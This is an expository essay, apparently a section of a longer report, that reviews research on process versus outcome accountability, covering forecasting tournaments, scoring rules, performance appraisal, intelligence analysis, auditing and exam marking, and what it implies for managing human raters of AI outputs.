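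Explaining a decision may make people reluctant to use a strategy like Take The Best, which ignores most clues, because "I considered everything" sounds more responsible than "I looked at one thing". Sluga designed an experiment to see how people adapt to two settings. In one setting, only weighing all the clues led to accurate decisions; in the other, only Take The Best did. Participants had to work out from feedback which setting they were in. He reports preliminary evidence that outcome-accountable people may adapt faster where ignoring clues works better, which hints that a demand for reasons could slow people down on such tasks.

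Sluga also expected outcome accountability to be better for puzzles that people tend to solve by sudden insight. He tested this with matchstick arithmetic, in which people correct an equation made of matchsticks, and remote associates, in which they find a word that links three others. The remote associates results gave some preliminary support to his prediction, but the overall results were mixed.

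### When to follow a rule

Raters usually work from written guidelines, so an employer also needs to know how each scheme affects people's use of a rule. In the experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants saw a student's grades in three courses and judged whether the student had graduated with honours. The researchers told them they would be right 70% of the time if they guessed "honours" for anyone with at least two A grades and "not honours" for everyone else. According to De Langhe, the outcome-accountable participants did worse than the control group because they strayed from this rule.

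If a rule is right 70% of the time, someone who always follows it gets 70 out of 100 students right. Someone who reverses 30 of its verdicts without knowing which are wrong gets about 49 right among the 70 she leaves alone and 9 among the 30 she reverses, for a total of 58. The rule fails often enough to tempt people to look for something better, but overriding it on a hunch is more likely to introduce a mistake than to fix one.

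When the rule is wrong more often than right, reversing some of its verdicts at random improves accuracy instead. If the rule were right only 40% of the time, following it for 100 judgments would give 40 correct ones, while reversing 30 of its verdicts at random would give 46 on average, with 28 correct among the 70 kept and 18 among the 30 reversed.

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that in a task where clues predicted the outcome imperfectly, process accountability led people to stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability led them to stray too far. They conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend partly on how well the prescribed rule works and on how unpredictable the outcome is. When outcomes are hard to predict, it is also hard to tell whether a poor result came from a bad rule or from chance.

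In two further studies, group norms that focused people on themselves reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, and norms that focused them on others reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability. In her dissertation, *Systemic incongruity*, Patil (2014) argues that such mismatches help because conflicting signals make people think more flexibly. For example, a workplace that rewards careful procedure but also prizes individualism gives its staff reasons both to follow a rule and to question it.

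Patil points out that people who conform too readily cannot adapt when the task changes, while people who deviate too readily make decisions that nobody can predict or rely on. An AI developer faces both problems. Letting each rater improvise avoids the shared mistakes of a bad guideline, but one rater may then praise an answer that another criticises, and the model learns from inconsistent ratings.

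### Three rating tasks

None of these experiments studied people who rate AI outputs, so we can only infer from their results which rating tasks favour which scheme. The phone and bug experiments also gave people the right answer after every practice judgment. Raters who never find out whether they were right cannot learn from experience how much each clue matters.

Checking claims against a source is probably the most elemental kind of rating. Suppose a rater compares an AI summary with the original news article and counts the statements that the article doesn't support. She can check each statement separately, and each error adds one to the total. The phone experiments suggest that process accountability could help here, especially with raters who would otherwise skim. She also has to choose what to read, and expecting to explain themselves seemed to help students in the mentoring experiment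 with that choice. But the count becomes a poor measure of quality if one false statement undermines the rest of the summary, as a wrong diagnosis would in a summary of a medical report.

Raters applying a safety rubric have to decide when to follow it. A rubric might tell them to mark down any answer that names a dangerous combination of household chemicals. This works for an answer that explains how to make a toxic gas, but it also penalises one that warns against mixing bleach with ammonia. The task is configural, because the same words are dangerous in one answer and useful in another. Process accountability would probably make raters apply the rubric more consistently, including to the warning. Outcome accountability would give them a reason to make an exception for the warning, but also to override the rubric when it was right. The case for process accountability therefore gets stronger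 as the rubric becomes more accurate.

Choosing the better of two essays is the most configural of the three tasks, because the effect of one feature depends on the rest of the essay and on the reader. A joke may improve a travel essay but ruin a eulogy. An experienced rater may judge an essay by comparing it with others she remembers, and then struggle to explain her choice. The experiments provide little evidence that asking her to justify her choice would make it more accurate, but they provide no evidence in favour of outcome accountability either. Many pairs of essays also have no right answer to score her choice against.

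## What happened when forecasters were randomly assigned to each scheme?

Most laboratory experiments on accountability last a single session and use questions whose answers the researchers already know. Chang and colleagues studied accountability over many months, on questions nobody could answer yet, during the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy beat those who were held accountable for method, although the difference between individuals in the two groups was small.

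### Ten months of political questions

The season ran from 22 August 2014 to 10 June 2015. The 1,850 forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. They gave probabilities, and could also write reasons and change a forecast until the question closed. They were an unusual group because 94% had finished four years of higher education and 39% had taken part the year before.

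All the forecasters first took a 90-minute online course in forecasting methods, such as searching for relevant information, adjusting forecasts as news arrives and reviewing past mistakes. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. About a third of the forecasters worked alone and the rest worked in teams of about 13. The differences between the schemes were similar for individuals and teams, so the results combine the two groups.

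All three groups learned how the questions turned out, although the process group got no accuracy scores until the season was over. A process forecaster who had given a missile test a 90% chance could still see that the test hadn't happened. Many raters of AI outputs don't get this kind of feedback. If the process forecasters used it, the experiment probably understates how much the two schemes would differ in a workplace where people never learn whether they were right.

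### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The outcome group received Brier scores, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens and 1.125 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes an event has probability p but reports q, she can expect a score of

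2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first part, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second part is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 75% and says 75%, her expected score is 0.375. If she says 100% to sound decisive or 50% to be cautious, it rises to 0.5.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Chang and colleagues also report results using absolute distance, which adds up the gaps without squaring them. Under that rule, the same forecaster can expect a score of 0.75 if she honestly says 75%, but a better, lower score of 0.5 if she says 100%. Forecasters scored by absolute distance therefore do best by reporting the outcome they think more likely as certain.

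Mistakes of this kind occur in practice. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on several forecasting sites, including Good Judgment Open, is not proper, so forecasters there sometimes have an incentive to hide their best estimate. Even a proper rule can fail to elicit honest forecasts if people care about their rank, and the outcome group saw its accuracy rankings. A forecaster who wants to finish first may exaggerate for the same reason as a participant competing for one of five prizes.

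### How the researchers scored good method

Half of the 100 process points came from behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and opening news stories. Each behaviour counted equally. The forecaster with the worst behaviour score got 0 points and the one with the best got 50, so each forecaster's points also depended on how the others behaved.

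Forecasters learned roughly how the researchers produced this half of the score, but not which behaviours counted. This made it harder to collect points by opening news stories without reading them, but a forecaster with a low score could not tell whether to update more often or cite more sources.

The other half came from readers' ratings. Forecasters marked the best of their written reasons as "key comments", and an average of about eleven readers rated each one from one to five. The researchers corrected for harsh and lenient readers by measuring how much each reader's ratings tended to differ from others' ratings of the same comments.

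Process forecasters received their scores monthly, along with examples of good reasoning. For the first three months, they got the examples but no reader ratings. Outcome forecasters got an accuracy score each time one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Hybrid forecasters got both kinds of score. The outcome group had more frequent feedback and a simpler target, and either could explain part of its advantage.

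Process forecasters may also have been confused about how they would be judged. The study's *Appendix* reproduces a feedback letter to them that opens with a statement that they will be judged on "the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)". The rest of the letter describes the process score, so this may be a drafting slip. If the letter went out in that form, some process forecasters may have tried to maximise accuracy too, which would have made the groups more alike.

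### Which group was most accurate?

Chang and colleagues averaged the probabilities within each group to produce one forecast per question per day, and scored those averages on 135 questions.

| Group | Brier score of the average forecast | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% on the right answer |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 61% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |

The last column shows the probability a group would have to put on the right answer every time to earn its score. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.5. The process group did reliably worse than both other groups, but only by a few percentage points.

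The difference was smaller among individuals. Process forecasters scored about 0.018 worse than outcome forecasters, when a typical score was about 0.37. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers measured accuracy by absolute distance. Individual hybrid forecasters were as accurate as outcome forecasters.

The gap may be larger for the averages because averaging forecasts improves the Brier score more when forecasters disagree more. Suppose two forecasters put 60% and 90% on an event that occurs. They score 0.32 and 0.02, a mean of 0.17, but their average forecast of 75% scores a better 0.125. Two forecasters who both say 71% also have a mean score of 0.17, but averaging their forecasts doesn't improve it because they already agree.

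If process forecasters were almost as accurate individually but clearly worse when their forecasts were averaged, they may have disagreed with one another less. That would fit the worry that people who follow the same guidelines make the same mistakes. The evidence is only suggestive, because Chang and colleagues calculated the individual and group scores in different ways. But the possibility matters for AI feedback, because pooling more ratings does not remove a mistake that the raters share.

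### A gap that grew

Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first, because guidelines protect beginners from obvious errors, and outcome accountability to do better later, as people learned for themselves which methods worked. The results supported the second prediction more than the first. On the earliest questions, individual outcome and process forecasters were practically level, with a difference of 0.001, and the process group started reliably ahead in only one of the four analyses. By the end of the season, the individual outcome forecasters were ahead by about 0.04.

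The outcome group's average forecasts also increased their lead while a question was open, by about 0.04 over the process group's and about 0.03 over the hybrid group's. Over the whole season, the lead over the process group grew by only about 0.01. This suggests that the outcome group was better at moving towards the right answer as evidence came in. That is odd, because the process score rewarded frequent updating, but process forecasters didn't know that it did, and a person can update often without moving far enough.

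The outcome group's lead grew more steeply when accuracy was measured by absolute distance. Since that measure favours extreme probabilities, part of the growth may reflect forecasts becoming more extreme. Exaggeration can't explain all of it, because the Brier score penalises exaggeration and the outcome group did better on that too.

Learning from feedback is the most obvious explanation for the widening gap, but differences in dropout may also have affected it. Among those working alone, 86% of outcome forecasters stayed to the end, compared with 82% of hybrid and 78% of process forecasters. If the process scheme drove away good forecasters who disliked having their reasons graded, the group would have become less accurate even if nobody's judgment got worse. If it mostly drove away careless forecasters, the true gap was wider than the measured one. The higher dropout rate is also a practical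 problem, since an employer has to replace the people who leave.

### Why didn't rewarding good method work better?

The process group's poor result is puzzling because use of the recommended methods was associated with accuracy. Whenever forecasters submitted a prediction, they could tick which of ten concepts from the training they had used. They ticked 1.6 on average. The Appendix shows that people who ticked more were more accurate, and that this relationship was about equally strong under every scheme. It should have been weaker in the process group if those forecasters had been ticking boxes mechanically.

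Yet process forecasters were less accurate than outcome forecasters who reported using the same number of concepts. Each extra concept per forecast was associated with an improvement in accuracy of about 0.04 standard deviations, while being in the process group was associated with a deficit of about 0.10. Even if the concepts caused the improvement, process forecasters would have needed between two and three more per forecast to match the outcome group, which is more than people used in total.

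Looking for comparable past events may not be what makes forecasters accurate, since those who do it may also be careful in many other ways. If that care explains their accuracy, paying everyone to look for comparable events would spread the habit without making forecasters more careful. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it noticed that its best raters open more sources and started rewarding raters for opening them. Raters would then open more sources, but their ratings wouldn't necessarily improve.

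Chang and colleagues argue that their guidelines were sound because training in them had improved accuracy in earlier experiments. In this season's tournament, however, the average forecast of outcome-accountable forecasters who had received no training scored 0.27, no worse than the 0.28 of those who had. If the methods did little to improve a group's average forecast that year, rewarding people for using them could not have improved it much either.

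Another possibility is that half of the process score measured the wrong thing. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared readers' average ratings of 5,190 written reasons from this season with the accuracy of the accompanying forecasts, relative to other recent forecasts on the same question. The correlation was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Readers could identify some of the worst forecasts, but among the middling and good ones, higher-rated reasons did not come with better forecasts.

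Readers tended to give longer reasons higher ratings. The correlation between their ratings and a measure of word count was 0.62, although longer reasons did not accompany better forecasts. A forecaster could therefore have raised their process score by writing more. Readers also barely marked people down for extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of a bad forecast among the sixty features of reasoning that Karvetski and colleagues examined.

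Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because a forecaster who sensibly gives an event a 10% chance will appear wrong one time in ten, however good the explanation. Ratings were better at predicting a forecaster's overall accuracy. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations, the correlation between average rating and accuracy over the season was 0.40. But readers also missed useful information in the explanations. When a language model scored the same text for the sixty features, its scores had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on single forecasts, about three times the readers' figure.

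Human readers did better in a later forecasting study, which Karvetski and colleagues also analysed. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was for updating their own forecasts. These ratings correlated at 0.19 with accuracy on single forecasts, slightly better than the language model's 0.16. Participants still favoured long explanations. The weak result in the 2014–15 season is therefore clearer evidence against the process score that Chang and colleagues built than against grading reasons in general.

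### Do better explanations help other people?

The one clear success of process accountability was more persuasive explanations. The readers who rated the comments had already made forecasts on the same questions and could revise them after reading a comment. They revised their forecasts after 10.6% of readings when the comment's author was accountable for process, 9.9% when the author was in the hybrid group and 8.2% when the author was accountable for outcomes.

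Of these revisions, 85% made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average gain per revision was about the same whether a process or an outcome forecaster wrote the comment. Suppose 1,000 people read comments by process forecasters and another 1,000 read comments by outcome forecasters. If the 85% applies to both groups, the process comments lead to about 90 improved forecasts and 16 worsened ones, and the outcome comments lead to about 70 and 12. The process comments do more good in total only because more people act on them.

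The 85% figure probably overstates the comments' effect. A reader who revises a month-old forecast has also seen another month of news, and on a question about whether something will happen by March, the passing of time is itself evidence. She might have revised her forecast in the same direction without reading any comments. This should affect all three groups alike, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but a comment accounts for only part of the improvement that followed it.

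Process and hybrid forecasters also got usefulness ratings about 0.15 points higher on the five-point scale. According to the Appendix, most of this advantage came from writing longer comments and using more of the training concepts. The difference between the schemes was no longer significant after controlling for both.

A separate analysis suggests that a comment's persuasiveness had little to do with its quality. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, studied about 8,500 comments that forecasters in this tournament had read as "tips". Higher-rated comments changed more readers' minds, with a correlation of 0.45. But a comment's rating had a correlation of only 0.01 with whether the revisions after it were improvements, and its persuasiveness had a correlation of only 0.06. Many comments had led to only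 one revision, so the last two figures are noisy and probably too low, but readers still had trouble telling which comments would help them.

Quotations, numbers and mentions of news articles in comments were associated with high ratings and with changed forecasts. The comments that improved forecasts contained more words such as "though", "since" and "whereas", which people use to qualify a claim or connect it to a reason. Schwartz and colleagues found these patterns after controlling for comment length. The patterns are only correlations, but they suggest that readers respond more to visible signs of research than to careful argument.

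In the tournament, this did little damage. Authors had no stake in getting readers to believe anything in particular, and readers had already thought about the question and wanted to be right. Most revisions improved the forecast, so more persuasive comments led to more improvement. If only 40% of revisions had been improvements, the extra persuasiveness of the process comments would have done harm. Per 1,000 readings, they would have worsened 21 more forecasts than they improved, compared with 16 for the outcome comments.

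Reviewing AI ratings can come closer to that second case. A rater who has already chosen the elegant answer with the wrong date for the Suez Canal writes her reasons to defend that choice. If her employer grades the reasons, she has an incentive to make them long, specific and full of quotations. A reviewer who hasn't looked up the date may approve the rating because the explanation is good. The tournament results support asking raters for reasons when a colleague will combine them with her own knowledge, but they give much less support to treating a convincing explanation as evidence that the rating is right.

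### Did accountability itself improve accuracy?

Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters with no accountability did much worse than accountable ones. Their average forecast scored 0.41, the same as assigning a 55% probability to the right answer every time, while a comparison group of outcome-accountable forecasters scored 0.28. Chang and colleagues conclude that outcome accountability was about twice as effective as process accountability.

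The comparison with forecasters who had no accountability is the weakest part of the study. These forecasters used a separate platform, and the researchers recruited them through press coverage of earlier seasons and set fewer entry requirements for them. One passage of the paper describes random assignment between accountability and no accountability on that platform. Two others say that assignment to the group without accountability was not random, and one of them adds that the people compared were not well matched. The safest reading is that the comparison was not random.

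The unaccountable forecasters also received no training or feedback. Chang and colleagues note that training does not seem to explain the difference, because outcome-accountable forecasters did just as well without it. But forecasters who are told three times a month how wrong they were can correct themselves even if nobody holds them to account. The experiment had no group that received accuracy scores without accountability, so feedback may explain part of the difference between 0.41 and 0.28.

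Later work gives the general claim some support. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned some forecasters to be scored on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers. These forecasters were as accurate about real events as those scored on the events themselves under a proper scoring rule, and both groups did better than a control group. So a well-designed target seems to help, even when it is not the outcome itself. But this study did not grade forecasters on their methods. Later tournament research does not appear to have repeated the comparison between process and outcome accountability, so the ranking of the schemes still depends on one experiment.

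That experiment tested only one version of each scheme. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could blame the process group's result on vague guidelines or slow feedback, and that individual advice on each method might have helped. They also never varied the hybrid group's equal weights. A fair reading is that this process scheme, with this score, did worse than simple accuracy scoring in a setting that suited accuracy scoring very well.

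### What AI raters don't have

Several of the conditions that helped outcome accountability in the tournament are rare in AI feedback work.

| | Tournament | AI rating |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Every scored question got one within months | Many comparisons never have one |
| News of whether you were right | About three times a month | Often little or none |
| Second thoughts | Allowed until the question closed | Usually one judgment per task |
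| Readers per explanation | About eleven | Often a single reviewer |
| Evidence about good method | Three years of scored forecasts | Mostly the employer's opinion |
| Penalty for a bad score | A low score or rank | Possible loss of the work |

Process scores are more reliable when they average the ratings of more readers. Karvetski and colleagues compared pairs of tournament readers who had rated many of the same explanations and found an average correlation of only 0.33 between their ratings. By a standard formula, the average of eleven such readers would correlate at about 0.84 with the average of another eleven. The tournament's process scores were therefore fairly stable, even if they measured the wrong thing. An employer who relies on one reviewer per explanation would get a score that depends heavily on who the reviewer was.

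The lack of feedback weakens the case for outcome accountability in AI rating. On the earliest questions, individual forecasters were about equally accurate under either scheme, though the outcome group's average forecast was already slightly better. Individual outcome forecasters gained an advantage as the season went on, as one would expect if they were learning from their results. A rater who never hears whether she was right cannot learn this way, so the early results are probably the better guide to how she would do.

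## What do professions that grade judgment show?

In the forecasting tournament, forecasts could eventually be checked against events. Most employers who grade judgment can't check it that way. A manager's rating of an employee or an examiner's mark for an essay can be called right only by a standard that somebody has chosen, and the same is true of most ratings of AI outputs. The evidence from other professions therefore depends on what counted as right and who decided.

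| Judgment | What counted as right | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ratings, in experiments | A score built into a video, or a count of correct work | Researchers |
| A bankruptcy case, in an experiment with regulators | Getting the facts in the file right; no verdict was correct | The researcher |
| Intelligence reports | Good method under written standards, and sometimes later events | The Director of National Intelligence |
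| Financial audits | Whether the evidence justified a closer look | The auditor's superiors |
| Exam scripts | A mark agreed in advance | Senior examiners |

### Rating employees on video

Research on performance appraisal comes closest to AI feedback work because it studies raters. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 students played managers over two weeks and watched videos of four subordinates. The researchers set each subordinate's true score by varying the share of good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing were more accurate, whereas justification didn't help in the bug experiments.

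But accountability also made the students easier to sway. Among students who heard that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low, the accountable ones gave more favourable ratings than the unaccountable ones.

Knowing someone else's opinion can also push ratings down. In *The social context of accountability* (Corrigan, 1994), 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, which is close to process accountability, and some expected a reward for coming close to the true scores, which is outcome accountability. Half of the women also heard that a supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's view gave harsher ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate.

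Contrary to Corrigan's prediction, accountable raters who had not heard the supervisor's view neither thought in more complex ways nor rated more accurately. She also found that raters who knew the view kept up the quality of their thinking if they were accountable for both process and outcome. This slightly favours hybrid schemes, but it was an unexpected result in a single master's thesis, and it concerns how people thought rather than how accurate they were.

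Tetlock had found that people held accountable for their judgments shift towards their audience's opinion when they know what it is. The dissertation *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) tested this on students who expected to justify their ratings to one of their own professors. It added a control group to check how much of the shift accountability causes, and that group's results cast doubt on Tetlock's conclusions. The raters seemed to worry mainly about giving someone a bad rating.

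The kind of error in Corrigan's study matters more for some AI rating tasks than for others. Suppose three answers deserve 4, 6 and 8 points out of 10, and a rater gives them 3, 5 and 7. Each score is a point too low, but she would still pick the better answer in every pair. Her error therefore affects a developer that uses the scores themselves, but not one that uses only preference comparisons. A reviewer's opinion about one kind of answer, such as detailed ones, does more damage because it can change which answer wins a comparison.

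### Do accountable people remember more?

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (Schillemans, 2022) tested professionals as well as students. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the chief executive of a bankrupt semi-public organisation, nine suggesting mismanagement and nine suggesting innocence. They had limited time and could not take notes or go back to earlier evidence. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified their rating with everything relevant they could remember.

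The first two samples, 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals, can't be used to judge the effect of accountability, because many participants missed the sentence telling them that someone would assess their judgment. An employer could make the same mistake by mentioning reviews once in a long contract. In the third sample, 85 judges and other legal professionals, Schillemans made accountability harder to miss by leading some participants to expect to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. They recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer factual errors than the others, but they were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each other in their written reasons.

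Schillemans compared accountability with no accountability, so the experiment doesn't show whether process or outcome accountability works better. The experiment also had no correct verdict. "Accuracy" meant not misstating the file, so a participant could remember all 18 items and still draw a foolish conclusion. In the first two samples, participants who read the incriminating evidence last thought mismanagement more likely, and this effect was if anything stronger among the professionals. According to the article's abstract, accountability prevented that bias, but the tests reported for the third sample cover only recall, errors and reasoning style.

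Better attention could also explain Mero and Motowidlo's result, because the students in their study had to remember videos of four people. If so, accountability would help AI raters most with material they can lose track of, such as a long conversation or a forty-page report, and less with two short answers shown side by side.

The file suggests that reviewers can check ratings that have no right answer by verifying the facts raters cite. Nobody can prove that one birthday poem is better than another, but a reviewer can check a rater's claim that the first poem never mentions the birthday girl's name. This would catch raters who did not read the poems, but not those with poor taste.

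### When reasons make ratings worse

Asking for reasons has also backfired. In *Improving the Accuracy of References*, McCurrach asked 211 supervisors and managers to act as referees for four call-centre employees they saw in videos. Half had to give reasons for each personality rating. Their ratings were less accurate than the other half's, and they felt no more accountable.

The harm probably came from writing the reasons, since the form created no accountability pressure that could have caused it. People may have rated whatever they could most easily put into words. McCurrach also gave some participants money at the start as a token of appreciation, and this had no meaningful effect on accuracy. They kept the money however well they rated, so the result isn't evidence against paying for accuracy.

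The two experiments in which raters wrote reasons therefore had conflicting results. Mero and Motowidlo's students rated work performance and expected the experimenter to read a justification of their ratings, while McCurrach's managers rated personality and filled in a box beside each trait. An AI developer's rating form, with a comment field for every score, is more like McCurrach's, which is a reason to test such a form with and without those fields before assuming that they help.

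Telling raters that they are accountable for accuracy may help a little. In Doyle's *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, 150 people rated four trainers on video. Some were anonymous, some had a reason to appease, and some were accountable for accuracy. The accountable raters were better than the anonymous ones at judging how good each trainer was overall compared with the others, but this was only one of four measures of accuracy. Even if accountability had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one "significant" difference about 19% of the time.

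### Paying raters to be accurate

Kusterer and Sliwka (2022), in *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, tested a purer form of outcome accountability. They hired 780 online workers to type out text from blurry images, ten pages of ten images each. Other people, acting as supervisors, saw a worker's results on one or four pages and estimated the percentage correct across all ten pages. The computer had counted every correct entry, so each estimate could be compared with the true percentage.

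Some supervisors earned the same whatever they wrote. Others started with $4 and lost money according to the square of their error, so that a mistake of 10 points cost 4 cents and a mistake of 50 points cost $1. Some workers' pay also depended on the rating, rising by 2 cents a point. These are the average ratings from supervisors who saw one page, when the true average was about 42.5:

| | Supervisor's pay fixed | Supervisor paid for accuracy |
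|---|---|---|
| Worker's pay fixed | 43.2 | 42.6 |
| Worker's pay rises with rating | 51.5 | 46.7 |

Supervisors gave generous ratings to strangers they would never meet, but only when the ratings affected the strangers' pay. After controlling for which page each supervisor had seen, Kusterer and Sliwka found that paying supervisors for accuracy reduced this generosity by about two-thirds.

Their model explains why. The supervisor makes her best guess and then adds some leniency, equal to

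c(w + b) / (a + p).

Here c is how much she cares about the worker, w is how much the worker's pay rises with the rating, and b is any pleasure the worker takes in a high rating. In the denominator, a is how much she cares about accuracy for its own sake and p is how much she is paid for it. If a is 1 and her employer raises p from 0 to 2, her leniency falls by two-thirds.

Supervisors who shared money more generously in a separate task were no more lenient than the others when the worker's pay was at stake. This contradicts one of the model's predictions, that kinder supervisors are more lenient, especially when pay is at stake. The more generous supervisors also spent 28% longer on the rating and made smaller errors, so an employer who wants accurate reviews may not need to look for unkind reviewers.

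Letting supervisors see four pages instead of one reduced their squared errors by roughly as much as paying them for accuracy did. An AI developer with a limited budget could fund time and sources for raters to check claims before it funds bonuses for accuracy.

A rater has no such reason to be lenient toward an AI answer, because it earns no wages. The reviewer who checks the rater's work does have a reason to be lenient, because a contractor may lose her job over a bad review. The experiment is therefore more relevant to spot checks than to the ratings themselves. If developers base raters' pay on review scores, those scores will probably be too high unless someone also checks the reviewers.

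### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Politicians blame intelligence agencies both for failing to predict attacks and for warning of threats that turn out not to exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". Critics said that the agencies had failed to connect the dots before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later that they had connected too many before the invasion of Iraq, where no weapons of mass destruction turned up. An agency under such pressure can issue more warnings after a miss and fewer after a false alarm without getting any better at telling real threats from harmless ones.

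The same could happen to raters who flag harmful AI answers. Suppose a batch contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, and the two kinds often show similar signs of harm.

| Rater | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to flag | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Quick to flag | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Better at telling them apart | 16 | 16 | 32 |

(The signs of harm follow two bell curves, one standard deviation apart for the first two raters and two for the third.) If her employer complains only about missed harm, the first rater can immediately start rating like the second. The complaints will stop, although she makes as many errors as before. To see whether accountability has made her more skilled, the employer has to count false alarms as well as missed harm.

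A rater's employer may still want her to flag more responses, because failing to flag instructions for making a nerve agent is worse than wrongly flagging a warning about bleach. Tetlock and Mellers would have intelligence agencies only set out the trade-offs between such errors, and the politicians who oversee the agencies would debate in public how much weight each kind of error should get. If the weights are public, it is harder to mistake a change in them for an improvement in judgment.

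Analysts can also avoid being proved wrong by writing vaguely. If they write that a new leadership "will probably" be cautious, while "raising the possibility" of sharp changes, almost any outcome will fit the report. Tetlock and Mellers regard this as a sensible response to unfair blame, and they recommend numerical probabilities because vague words cannot be scored. AI raters can do the same thing by calling two answers "about the same" whenever choosing between them looks risky.

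People can game accuracy scores too. In their chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady growth, which hurt the company. An intelligence manager could raise his unit's accuracy by having it predict easier things. A rater who can skip tasks could do the same, so her employer would have to compare her with others who rated the same items.

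Some accurate warnings also look wrong afterwards, as when an agency predicts an attack and the government prevents it. This problem hardly arises in AI rating, because a rater's opinion doesn't change facts such as the date the Suez Canal opened. Factual ratings are easier to score than forecasts in this respect, provided someone looks up the fact.

### Can reviewers agree on what good method is?

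The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that intelligence analysts are often more accountable for following procedures than for accuracy. The agencies assume that good procedures will lead to accurate judgments. Tetlock and Mellers pointed out that the agencies could test this assumption by comparing supervisors' ratings of analysts' methods with the accuracy of the analysts' later judgments. They suspected that supervisors might rate analysts' methods higher when they shared the analysts' conclusions.

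*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different reviewers would give the same report the same mark, a more basic question than whether such marks predict accuracy. It used the rubric that the US intelligence community uses to check reports against its standards. The reviewers were fifteen people with experience of marking essays, who all had or were working towards research degrees in the humanities. They trained for two hours and practised on sample reports until they seemed to agree, then graded 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems over four days.

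Agreement between single graders was poor. On the scale the researchers used, where 1 is perfect agreement, "poor" means less than 0.40. Averages over several graders were good to excellent. If single graders have a reliability of r, the average of k graders has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.35, the combined reliability of three graders is 0.62, which counts as "good". Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three for real reports, which are harder to grade than the made-up ones in their study. The graders were not intelligence staff, who might agree more. But they had a detailed rubric and a shared training session, and many reviewers of AI ratings can't expect to have both.

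Supervisors who rate the same employee agree more closely than the raters Marcoci and colleagues studied. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability* puts the average correlation between supervisors' ratings at 0.65, across 132 samples. Part of the gap may come from how agreement was measured. Two supervisors' ratings can correlate perfectly even if one always gives lower marks, whereas Marcoci and colleagues counted such differences as disagreement. These differences matter to a contractor who fails a review because she was assigned the harsher reviewer.

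The rubric also shows how a standard about outcomes can turn into one about method. Its levels for the item on accurate judgments are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how plainly a report's judgments are stated, so a report can get the top mark and still be wrong. A form for AI raters could have the same problem if reviewers fill in its "accuracy" box without looking anything up.

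Using three reviewers would make process scores fairer, but as the tournament showed, a stable score can still measure the wrong thing.

### Auditors who check and find nothing

Auditors examine a company's accounts for errors and fraud. Regulators want them to be sceptical, which means following up a figure that looks odd even when the client has a plausible explanation. Most odd figures are harmless, so good auditors spend a lot of time on checks that reveal no problem.

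*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel et al., 2016) found that superiors penalise auditors for justified scepticism when it uncovers no error. The superiors were supposed to judge whether the extra work was reasonable given what the auditor knew, but the result also influenced their judgment.

Suppose one odd figure in ten hides an error. An auditor who investigates all ten will catch it, but nine of her investigations will find nothing and disappoint her superior. A colleague who investigates none will save time, and nobody may ever discover the error he missed. If they are rewarded for how each case turns out, she will learn to stop investigating odd figures.

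AI raters who check facts are in a similar position. Most dates in a chatbot's answers are presumably right, so a rater who looks up every one will usually take longer to reach the same rating she would have given without checking. If her employer tracks her time and her agreement with other raters, she will look like a slow worker with ordinary results. To reward the checking, a reviewer would have to decide whether it was worthwhile before learning what it found.

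### Pre-marked exam scripts

Exam boards that mark on screen often check their markers with "seeds", scripts whose marks senior examiners have already agreed. The software mixes the seeds into a marker's ordinary work. If her marks differ too much from the agreed ones, the board can stop her from marking, have a senior examiner go through the mark scheme with her, and have someone else re-mark her scripts. AI companies use gold questions in much the same way.

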